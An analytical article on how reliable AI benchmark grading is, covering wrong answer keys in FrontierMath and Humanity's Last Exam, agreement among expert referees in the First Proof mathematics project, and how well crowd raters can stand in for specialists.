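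A second expert can check an answer key by reading the author's solution or by solving the question without it. Reading is much quicker, but the reader can easily miss an error in a plausible derivation. Solving is a better test, but a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days.

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is an early example of checking an answer key by having other experts solve the questions. One expert answered each question without seeing the key, then read the author's explanation and suggested changes. The author revised the question, and a second expert answered it. These experts had doctorates or were studying for them. They matched the key 65% of the time, or 74% once the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts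 recognised afterwards. The other 26% isn't the key's error rate, because it includes both faulty questions and expert mistakes that nobody recognised. The check also couldn't catch mistakes that the experts shared with the author.

Once the answer key is fixed, grading is mechanical. In FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it gets one point if the answer matches the key and zero otherwise. If the problem's author dropped a minus sign in the key, a model that solved the problem correctly gets the same zero as a model that made no progress.

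A missing assumption can cause the same problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the CritPt benchmark. The question asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four.

### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, another mathematician reviewed each problem blind, and a second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers, six missing assumptions and two problems whose answers were too easy to guess. Two wrong answers in 35 is about 6%, close to the one in twenty that Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2*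 (2026) reports from early human reviews. If the missing assumptions also count as errors, and all eight faults were in different problems, the rate is 23%. The low early estimate may have depended partly on what the reviewers counted as an error.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe. On 11 May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but held back new scores until people had reviewed the flags. It released the corrected version on 12 June and listed the changes on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) page.

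| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI called the errors "fatal" in May and "small but critical" in its June newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The two descriptions are compatible, because a small mathematical slip, such as a lost sign, can change the final answer and so invalidate the grading. Audits usually find such errors alongside obvious misprints that don't affect the answer. In Leipzig, an AI review flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 mostly minor wording changes and the removal of three questions. Epoch's 42% includes every problem it corrected or removed, so the share with a wrong final answer is probably lower.

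After the correction, all scores rose, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Digital Applied reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, which is slightly more than the correction can explain. A score of 35% on 50 problems is about 18 correct answers. If the correction had turned all 12 corrected problems from wrong to right, and the model had failed all seven removed problems, its score would have been 30 out of 43, or about 70%. The two figures come from different runs, and chance or different settings probably account for some of the rise.

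The low estimate of errors also affected Epoch's conclusions about AI. In its earlier analysis, models had solved 57% of the problems. Epoch allowed for errors in 10% and judged that about 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. The audit left only 58% of the problems unchanged, so faulty problems could have made up nearly all of the 43% that no model had solved. However, models had surely also solved some faulty problems where the error was harmless.

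### What wrong keys do to scores

Suppose that a fraction e of the answer keys is wrong, and that any answer matching a wrong key is also wrong. A model that answers every question correctly never matches those keys, so it scores at most 1 − e. If 42% of the keys were wrong, it would score at most 58%. A model could score higher only by matching some of the wrong keys, either because it made the same mistakes as the authors or because it had seen the keys.

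An imperfect model loses less. If it gives the right answer to a fraction a of the questions, whether or not the key is right, and never matches a wrong key, then

recorded score = a(1 − e)

and the wrong keys have cost it ae. This loss grows as the model improves, as the figures for a benchmark with 10% wrong keys show.

| Questions answered correctly | Recorded score | Points lost | Recorded failures that were correct answers |
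|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 45% | 5 | 9% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 9.5 | 66% |
| 100% | 90% | 10 | 100% |

When FrontierMath was new, every model tested solved less than 2% of it, so errors in the answer key made almost no difference to the scores. Nearly all the recorded failures were the models' own mistakes. But for a model that answers 95% of questions correctly, two-thirds of the recorded failures come from errors in the answer key.

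The formula also explains why rankings can stay the same when some answer keys are wrong. It multiplies every model's score by the same 1 − e, which keeps the order but shrinks the gaps. Smaller gaps make it more likely that closely matched models swap places by chance. Wrong keys also make progress look smaller. A model that improves from 90% to 99% has cut its errors by nine-tenths, but if 10% of the keys are wrong, its recorded errors fall only from 19% to about 11%.

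### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented a benchmark of 2,500 questions across dozens of academic subjects. The organisers' selection method probably concentrated errors in the benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the published version of the paper, that a question went to human review only if leading models failed it. A question with a wrong answer key passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

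The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000 passed the filter. If just 3.4% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those passed, about 18% of the questions that reached the reviewers would have a wrong key.

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, used human and AI reviewers to audit the chemistry and biology questions. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were contradicted by published research or misleading in light of it, and it released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks. Scale AI then ran its own check and estimated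 an error rate of 18%. Differing judgments about what counts as misleading may explain part of the gap, but even by the makers' figure, a perfect model would be marked wrong on nearly one question in five. The makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond.

The physics questions had even more faults. Ansari and colleagues, most of them physicists at Yale, took 202 text-only physics questions from the exam and had specialists review the 98 that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had failed on every attempt. The specialists blamed the question or its answer key in 86 cases, the automatic grading in four and the model in eight. The researchers then dropped the 86 faulty questions and compared six models' scores before and after. The last column of the table below shows the results of the formula above, with e = 86/202 and each model's corrected score as its true accuracy.

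| Model | Original score | Corrected score | Gain in points | Original score predicted by a(1 − e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.3% | 78.7% | 31.4 | 45.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 75.7% | 28.6 | 43.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 47.0% | 72.8% | 25.8 | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.0% | 64.9% | 23.9 | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 31.8% | 51.1% | 19.3 | 29.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.3% | 38.8% | 14.5 | 22.3% |

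The formula fits well. Stronger models gained more from the correction, and the original scores were only two to five points above the predictions, as one would expect if models sometimes matched the key on the faulty questions. The top three models had looked equal at 47%, but after correction they were spread over six points. Some of that gap may be artificial, because the specialists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. Any wrong key that it matched stayed in the set and still counted in its favour.

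Experts in the field also wrote the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter. The specialists reviewed every question, whether or not the model had failed it. They repaired 29 and dropped one.

### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

The strongest models now score high enough that a few wrong answer keys can account for most of their apparent failures. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists in theoretical physics contributed 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers, for instance by changing the number of dimensions, so they knew the method as well as anyone.

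OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and code execution, solved 49 of the 50 problems. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the researchers took these cases back to the contributors, the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every case, Astra's answer matched the corrected one. Each wrong answer key would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points, so four would have reduced it from 98% to 90%. The physicists conceded the errors despite any ownership bias, perhaps because a calculation can be redone and leaves little room for taste.

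Astra's one remaining failure is also partly due to how the author wrote the question. The problem gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. The author started with the equation, and so knew something a solver has to guess. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt", but they kept the problem because researchers sometimes face imprecise data of this kind. The wording of two other problems left a convention open, so the researchers made the answer key accept each convention the models had used.

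### Correcting keys towards the model

An audit that begins with the model's failures can make the model look better than it is. Suppose the answer keys to 10 of 100 questions are wrong. A model correctly answers 85 of the 90 questions with correct keys. On the other ten, it gives the right answer eight times and repeats the author's mistake twice, so its recorded score is 87. Reviewers examine the 13 recorded failures, find the eight wrong keys and raise the score to 95, although the model answered only 93 questions correctly. The two shared mistakes, which author and model may have picked up from the same textbook, are still marked correct because reviewers had no reason to check them.

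A reviewer may also be swayed by a fluent argument from the model, as Hwang and colleagues' experts may have been on questions written by other people. Someone auditing an answer key can also call a question ambiguous, which avoids marking the model wrong without anyone deciding what the correct answer is.

Some evidence suggests that human reviewers do more than approve what a model proposes. After the main review in Leipzig, authors corrected four more answers. Three of the corrections matched GPT-5.5 Pro's answer, but in the fourth the author's new answer differed from both the original key and the model's. The Yale specialists upheld the key against the model in eight of the 98 physics questions. These numbers are small and don't show how often a reviewer changed a correct key. Auditors could measure that by including some questions whose keys are known to be right, each with a persuasive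 but wrong objection from a model, and counting how many keys the reviewers change.

The better protection against a wrong answer key is for a specialist to solve the question before seeing the key or the model's answer. The Yale team came close to this with CritPt. They had no access to the official solutions, so specialists derived the answers to 56 of its 70 questions themselves. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against those answers, before anyone reworded the questions. Its published score on all 70 was 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in how the two evaluations graded answers.

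Solving every question afresh takes a lot of work, but auditors can do it for a random sample that includes questions on which the model and the key agree. In the example above, 87 of the model's answers matched the key, and in two of those cases both were wrong. A random check of 30 of the 87 would have a 57% chance of including at least one of those two cases.

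## How far do independent specialists agree with each other?

Independent specialists nearly always agree about whether an AI system's proof is correct. They disagree more about how well the proof is written, and about work in fields that often have no single fact to check.

The most detailed evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems whose solutions they have found but not yet published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (*First Proof*, 2026) released ten problems and kept their own answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the problems. They set no formal grading scheme at first, and explained that a human expert would have to judge the attempts because a problem can have several valid proofs or counterexamples.

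AI systems together solved at least six of the ten First Proof problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, but some solutions proved nearly impossible to vet. Mathematicians discussed the solutions on a message board. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's attempts looked likely to be correct until experts and other readers criticised it. Open discussion can find errors this way, but it doesn't record how many qualified people checked a proof and found nothing wrong.

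### Thirty referees and four grades

The second batch, in June 2026, was graded much more like a journal's peer review. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and collected 39 solutions, because a technical fault left one system without an answer to one problem. They replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. The problems' authors suggested referees, and 30 experts agreed to serve, three for each problem. The experts met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them graded each solution, and the editors then combined their recommendations into one verdict.

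| Grade | Meaning | Solutions with this verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreement is about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

Some referees asked where one grade ended and the next began. The editors told them that a solution with a mathematical error or gap needed minor revisions if the referee was so confident a mathematician in the field could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction, and major revisions otherwise. The editors also ruled that a correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

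The test is easier to apply than an instruction to judge how serious a gap is, but the answer still depends on the referee. A referee who has closed similar gaps will more readily trust a colleague to close this one.

At least one referee was not an independent specialist. On problem 2, about a strip of paper twisted into a Möbius band, a reviewer wrote of the papers cited in one solution that it was "pretty shocking that mine is not" among them. The missing paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem, so First Proof did not entirely separate problem contributors from referees. The complaint was fair, since the solution reproduced Schwartz's arguments with superficial changes and even kept his labels T, B, D and H. The mathematics was correct, however, and the verdict was minor revisions.

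Authors who suggest referees may also choose people who think as they do. If that happened here, the referees still accepted unfamiliar approaches. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds, and the authors had only a partial answer, a proof for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶. One AI system missed the connection behind that proof but proved the inequality for two families of fractions, including 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and showed that it fails everywhere between 1/3 and 1 except at 1/2. All three referees asked only for minor revisions. On problem 5, about an equation with random noise, three referees rated a proof essentially flawless although it used a different approach from the authors'.

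### How often the referees differed

The editors' summaries give the referees' grades for 24 of the 39 solutions. The referees agreed on 22 of these and disagreed on two (8%). For the other 15 solutions, the summaries describe the referees' opinions but don't list every grade. If the referees disagreed on all 15, the overall disagreement rate would be 44% (17 of 39). The true rate is probably much lower. For example, all three referees found the proofs in two of the 15 solutions correct and complete, which left only the top two grades to choose between.

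One of the two divided cases was a solution to problem 1, which asks whether a certain kind of infinite structure exists. Both referees thought the proof was correct, but one called the solution essentially flawless and the other wanted minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The first referee had also noticed bad writing, including a description of the strategy that was "at best misleading", but discounted it because no step of the proof relied on it.

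The other case was a solution to problem 8, on matroids, which generalise the idea of independence from linear algebra. The solution relied on a supposedly known result and cited two papers for it, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a lot of time on the gap and thought that the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether the solution needed major revisions or should be rejected, and the editors rejected it.

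In both cases the referees agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about how much the writing should count and how hopeful to be when a gap might be repairable. First Proof counts the top two grades as a pass, so the solution to problem 1 passed on either recommendation and the solution to problem 8 failed on either. The referees agreed on whether each of the 24 solutions passed or failed.

Identical grades could also hide some doubt. Three referees recommended major revisions for one solution to problem 10, in the theory of operator algebras. One placed the solution between major revisions and rejection because it did not prove the main technical result it needed. Another chose major revisions because the rest of the strategy seemed coherent.

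This agreement is impressive, but several features of the exercise made it easier to reach. Many of the solutions were plainly bad. Of the 22 unanimous verdicts, 12 were rejections, including two attempts to prove something false and one solution built on an invented definition. The referees also worked in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions, although the organisers told them to do so only for clarification and to make their own judgments. The same few people graded several solutions to each problem, and at least one referee reused a comment from one review in another. Because the 24 solutions cover only seven problems, they are closer to evidence from seven small panels than from 24 separate ones.

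The referees agreed less about the writing. On problem 7, all four systems correctly found a counterexample. Some referees thought one solution came closest to how a mathematician would write, and others preferred a different one. Only one of the four solutions drew a consensus that it fell below publication standards.

Referees could also see a problem's difficulty very differently from its authors. Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński, who contributed problem 1, wrote that they took several days to find their example. One referee said an expert who knew certain papers by Dan Turetsky and others well enough could solve it in a few hours. Both can be right, because Slaman and Kalociński had used a different idea, a variation on the rational numbers. But a specialist who knows the shortcut will find the same solution less original than one who doesn't. All three referees of another solution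 to this problem wanted revisions because it didn't cite work such as Turetsky's.

### Separate scores in the third batch

In October 2026, First Proof's organisers replaced a single grade with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes the double-blind review, in which about 30 referees scored five systems' attempts at ten problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two or three referees scored each solution on a scale from −1 to 1, and that a solution counted as correct if its average score for correctness was at least 0.5. The organisers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to leave a problem unanswered rather than submit a wrong proof.

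The separate scores for the same system differed widely. First Proof (2026) reported in its press release that ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls several AI models and checks their work, solved nine of the ten problems. Yet a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but the referees found the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions.

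When correctness and writing are scored separately, two referees who both think a proof is correct can give it the same correctness score, even if the writing bothers one of them more. Separate scores help less in cases like the matroid solution, where the referees struggled to decide how to grade a gap that someone might be able to fill.

Averaging also makes disagreement harder to see. Two referees' scores average 0.5 whether both give 0.5 or one gives 1 and the other 0. Scores of 1, 1 and −0.5 also average 0.5, so a solution could count as correct even though one of the three referees thought it failed. The organisers publish the referees' reports, so readers can tell whether the referees shared a mild reservation or one of them had a serious objection.

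### Professional work and conference papers

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them, and they agreed with each other 71% of the time.

Leaving ties aside, two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. If one piece really is better and graders make errors independently, each grader would have to pick the better piece about 82% of the time for them to agree 71% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71. But two lawyers could each apply a clear standard without error and still disagree, because one wants a short memo that a client will read and the other wants every risk covered. We can't tell from the 71% how much of the disagreement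 came from errors and how much from different standards.

In an older comparison from peer review, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two independent committees in 2014. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 43 papers, or 26%. When the conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23%. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, and at that rate random decisions would differ only about 35% of the time. In both years, one committee rejected roughly half or more of the papers that the other accepted.

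Kappa, which corrects for chance, puts these results on one scale.

| Who agreed, and on what | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof referees, four grades (24 solutions) | 92% | about 40% | about 0.86 |
| GDPval professionals, better of two pieces | 71% | about 50% | about 0.42 |
| NeurIPS committees, 2021, accept or reject | 77% | about 65% | about 0.34 |
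| NeurIPS committees, 2014, accept or reject | 74% | about 65% | about 0.26 |

The kappas are estimates from the published percentages. The first counts referees as agreeing on a solution only when they all gave it the same grade, and the second ignores ties.

The table's figures measure different kinds of agreement, so they don't show which fields agree more. First Proof's figure measures agreement within a panel whose members could talk to each other. The NeurIPS figures measure agreement between committees that had no contact, although reviewers within each committee could discuss a paper. This is a harder test because a forceful member can persuade a whole committee, and a different forceful member may persuade a second committee of the opposite view. Nobody has given First Proof's solutions to a second panel of 30 mathematicians. I would expect them to agree with the first panel about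 which proofs were correct, but perhaps not about which gaps were worth repairing.

Experts also disagree with their own earlier judgments, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) examines this alongside their disagreements with each other. If an expert regrades the same answers a month later and changes 15% of the verdicts for no particular reason, a second expert with the same knowledge and standards would also differ from the first on about 15%, because comparing the two is equivalent to comparing one expert on two occasions. A study that collects only one grade per answer from each expert, as First Proof did, can't separate this inconsistency from a real difference of opinion.

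### Why agreement is higher in some cases

How much specialists agree depends partly on the field. In mathematics, a referee who thinks a step is false can often prove it to the others. Two systems based their answers to problem 3 on results that did not appear in the papers they cited, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of these results. Every referee then recommended rejecting both solutions. A counterexample can't settle whether a legal analysis is comprehensive enough, which may be why the three annotators in the human-rights study described earlier agreed on that quality barely more than they would have by chance.

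Even within one field, agreement depends on how close the answers are in quality. If two specialists each have a 95% chance of recognising the better of two answers, and their errors are independent, they agree about 90% of the time. If the same two specialists compare answers so close that each has only a 60% chance, they agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. Hwang and colleagues' comparisons of AI research reports showed the same pattern.

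A grading scale with fewer grades can hide disagreement. Reducing First Proof's four grades to pass or fail removed both recorded disagreements. Agreement also depends on how many submissions fall near the pass line. Only three of the 39 First Proof solutions received major revisions, the grade just below a pass, so few were near the line. A conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions usually has many decent papers near the line, where a small change in one reviewer's opinion can reverse the decision. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. Among the accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations.

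### Does more expertise mean more agreement?

We might expect better-informed graders to agree more, and sometimes they do. One solution to problem 5, presented as a complete proof, misquoted a theorem at the decisive point. The theorem guaranteed a property almost everywhere, but the solution used it as though the property held everywhere. The editors noted that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error, yet all three referees recommended rejection.

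But a little more expertise can also reduce agreement. Suppose a proof has one fatal flaw, and two referees working separately are equally likely to notice it. They disagree when exactly one of them notices the flaw.

| Chance that a referee notices the flaw | Both notice | Both miss it | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 81% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |

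Two poorly informed referees agree as often as two well-informed ones, 82% of the time, but the poorly informed pair usually agree on the wrong verdict. Referees with a middling level of knowledge disagree most, and many specialists are probably at that level when they grade work just outside their own specialty. Better training could therefore lower agreement among a field's graders before raising it.

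Conversation can help here, because one referee who has seen the flaw can show it to the rest. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) gives the example of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles announced the proof in 1993, and questions from one referee, Nick Katz, exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired a year later. Once Katz had found the gap, nobody disputed for long that it existed.

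Even people with exceptional expertise cannot always resolve a disagreement by discussing it. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers claiming to prove the abc conjecture, a statement about how the prime factors of two numbers relate to those of their sum. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited Mochizuki in Kyoto in 2018 to discuss the proof, and left convinced that a central step did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. The papers later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but many number theorists still did not accept the proof.

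## When can crowd raters stand in for specialists?

Crowd raters can stand in for specialists when everything they need to judge an answer is on the page or in their own experience. They can tell whether an explanation is clear, whether its tone is kind or condescending, and whether it deals with what they wanted to know. If they have the source, they can check that it says what the answer claims. They usually can't catch mistakes that take outside knowledge to notice.

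Suppose an AI system recommends ibuprofen for back pain without warning that people who take the blood thinner warfarin should generally avoid it. Nothing in the answer would prompt a layperson to think of this contraindication. In law, a crowd rater can confirm that a quotation appears in a court's judgment, but will rarely know that a later court overruled that judgment or that the case depended on different facts. One of the proofs that First Proof's referees rejected failed because of the difference between "everywhere" and "almost everywhere", a distinction most people would consider pedantic.

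Crowd raters also miss errors in the answer itself. *Style Over Substance* (2023) had experts and crowd raters compare answers that differed in length and number of errors. It converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. The crowd's choices gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors a rating of 955. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the crowd would pick the correct answer about 51% of the time. The experts were good but not perfect at spotting factual errors.

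People can find an answer easy to understand and still have trouble judging it. Participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* said they understood the AI answers better than the doctors' answers, whether or not the AI answers were accurate. When they guessed who had written each answer, they were right only 50% to 53% of the time, and they were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones. If raters' confidence in their grades is equally uninformative, asking how sure they are won't show which grades to distrust.

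Even when raters have the source, their background matters. *LongEval* (2023) planted errors in summaries and tested whether raters could detect them, a yes-or-no task that needs no specialist knowledge. Workers screened for good records on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, were right 62% of the time, compared with 90% for freelancers with professional writing experience.

### Helpful answers and correct answers

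*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) includes an early comparison of lay and specialist grades. The researchers took 140 health questions from consumers and collected answers from clinicians, from Med-PaLM (a Google model for medical questions) and from Flan-PaLM (the general model Google adapted into Med-PaLM). Other clinicians and a panel of laypeople then rated the answers.

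| Who judged, and what they found | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople: helpful | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |
| Clinicians: omits important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Clinicians: could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Clinicians: contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

The laypeople did reasonably well. They rated the clinicians' answers highest and saw an improvement from Flan-PaLM to Med-PaLM, which clinicians confirmed when they found far fewer omissions and much less potential for harm. Incorrect content became slightly more common, although with 140 answers the increase could easily be chance. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM's more detailed answers left out less but had more room for mistakes. The helpfulness ratings showed the improvement but not the errors. The lay evidence is thin because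 the panel had five members and only one of them rated each answer.

Med-PaLM 2, the next version, produced a similar split. According to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), laypeople found its answers more helpful and relevant than Med-PaLM's, but its answers still did worse than physicians' at avoiding inaccurate or irrelevant information.

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) examined the reasons people give for preferring one long answer to another. They hired experts in seven fields and compared 50 of their explanations with 50 from crowd raters who had worked on WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd 20 times. Experts cited completeness as decisive 12 times and the crowd 6 times, while the crowd more often cited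 brevity and specific details. Both groups gave the most weight to whether an answer was easy to follow.

One expert marked down an answer about blood clots because it implied that blood thinners break clots down, which they can't do. WebGPT's crowd raters could check claims against documents the model had found, but only the claims those documents covered. The counts probably exaggerate the difference between the groups. The experts' explanations were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention accuracy, and the two groups judged answers to different questions.

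Later researchers dealt with the crowd's lack of knowledge mainly by hiring a few specialists instead, as Hwang and colleagues did, or by giving less specialised graders a reference answer. For *LFQA-E* (2024), researchers recruited ten people who worked in a relevant field or had taken relevant courses, and let them start only once they had reached 90% consistency on a trial set. The graders picked out the key information in the reference answer and checked which of two AI answers contained more of it, so they could compare answers about medicine or law through reading comprehension. This cost 33 to 50 cents per comparison, while Xu and colleagues paid their experts $3.25. But any mistake in the reference answer carries over into the grades.

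### A crowd that agrees with itself

Crowds and experts can disagree even on material that requires no special training. In Narayanan's study, described earlier, both panels scored news summaries on four qualities. The crowd raters' scores predicted one another well, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.63, but their overall scores had a correlation of 0.068 with the experts'. Narayanan tested several possible explanations for this gap.

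The crowd's scores were too consistent to be random error. A halo effect, the tendency to let one general impression colour every score, does not explain them either, although the researchers who collected the ratings had noticed one in the crowd. If the crowd had simply given their general impression four times, their scores should have followed the experts' overall scores, but the correlation was 0.068. The crowd also did not reward length, since the correlation between their scores and the length of a summary was never above 0.09.

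Narayanan also checked whether the model grader was too weak to predict the crowd's scores. Making the model 64 times larger raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd stayed at 0.05 or below. The experts' scores predicted the crowd's no better than the model's did. The result also held when Narayanan read the model's scores in a different way.

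None of this shows that the crowd did bad work, and Narayanan warns against reading it that way. The crowd raters were native English speakers who had passed a screening and earned about $12 an hour. But the result counts against the idea that people can judge whatever is on the page. One of the four qualities was consistency, meaning whether the summary stuck to the facts in the article, which anyone who reads both texts can check. The crowd's consistency scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.006, so raters who are able to judge a quality may still score something else.

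### Emotional support

Most people have comforted a friend, so laypeople might seem qualified to grade emotional support. In a study by Chi and colleagues, lay raters found friend-style and therapist-style AI replies about equally helpful. They also looked for three kinds of behaviour in the replies: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's account of who or what was to blame. About three laypeople rated each reply, and two clinically trained raters and two model graders scored the same behaviours.

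| Who agreed | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layperson with another | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| One trained rater with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay average with trained average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Each model grader with trained average | 0.67, 0.72 | 0.71, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.65 |

The first row gives intraclass correlations, which measure how far individual raters' scores match, and the other rows give weighted kappas.

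A single layperson's judgment of endorsement was nearly worthless. The lay average was much better, agreeing with the trained average about as well as the two trained raters agreed with each other. Averaging makes the laypeople look better in that comparison, but the improvement suggests that much of the lay error was random. When Chi and colleagues took a majority vote instead, laypeople found 18 of the 30 endorsements that both trained raters had marked, and reported no endorsement in 86% of the cases where both trained raters saw none.

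In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared crowd raters with three experts on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Across 21 qualities, median agreement (kappa) was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. The crowd's agreement with the experts exceeded 0.58 on only one quality, whether a reply expressed warmth or concern.

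Crowd raters often mistook dismissive replies for supportive ones. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the other person's trouble as something everyone goes through, but one crowd rater thought it validated the person's feelings. In 48% of the conversations where the experts found a dismissive reply, at least one crowd rater read it as validating or understanding, while the experts never split in that way. The crowd also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. The crowd raters for one set of conversations had received an hour's training, but they still did not reach the experts' level of agreement.

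### A non-expert and a professional team in astronomy

A pilot study in astronomy found even lower agreement, though it is weak evidence about expertise. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested whether AI systems could use older papers to propose research questions that later papers would take up. A non-expert and a professional annotation team independently labelled 90 questions as answered, partially addressed, posed but still open, or not addressed, with a kappa of 0.17. The non-expert labelled nine questions as not addressed, while the professional team labelled 24.

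These labels record what happened to a question, which is a different task from grading an answer. The non-expert was also the first author of one of the systems under test, although the labelling was blind to which system had produced each question. Mao attributes the disagreement to the labels, which left readers to decide how much progress counts as an answer. With only one non-expert and one professional team, the study can't show whether the disagreement came from a difference in expertise, because a second professional team might have disagreed with the first just as much.

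### The case for crowds

Crowd raters are cheap, which makes much larger studies possible. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) collected 47,320 judgments from 420 crowd raters for $3,673. They judged answers based on retrieved documents, like those an AI search engine writes after looking up web pages. Each rater answered seven questions about every pair of answers they saw, so having one person assess one pair cost about 54 cents. The attorneys in Yang and colleagues' study cost about $16 per judgment, enough to pay 30 crowd raters to assess a pair.

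The crowd's judgments were fairly reliable. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.19 at first, rose to 0.41 when the researchers dropped roughly the least competent quarter of raters, and reached 0.48 when they also excluded the fifth of pairs hardest to tell apart. Part of this rise is circular, because the method estimates competence largely from how well a rater's choices match everyone else's. Removing raters who disagree with the rest therefore raises agreement even if some of them were right.

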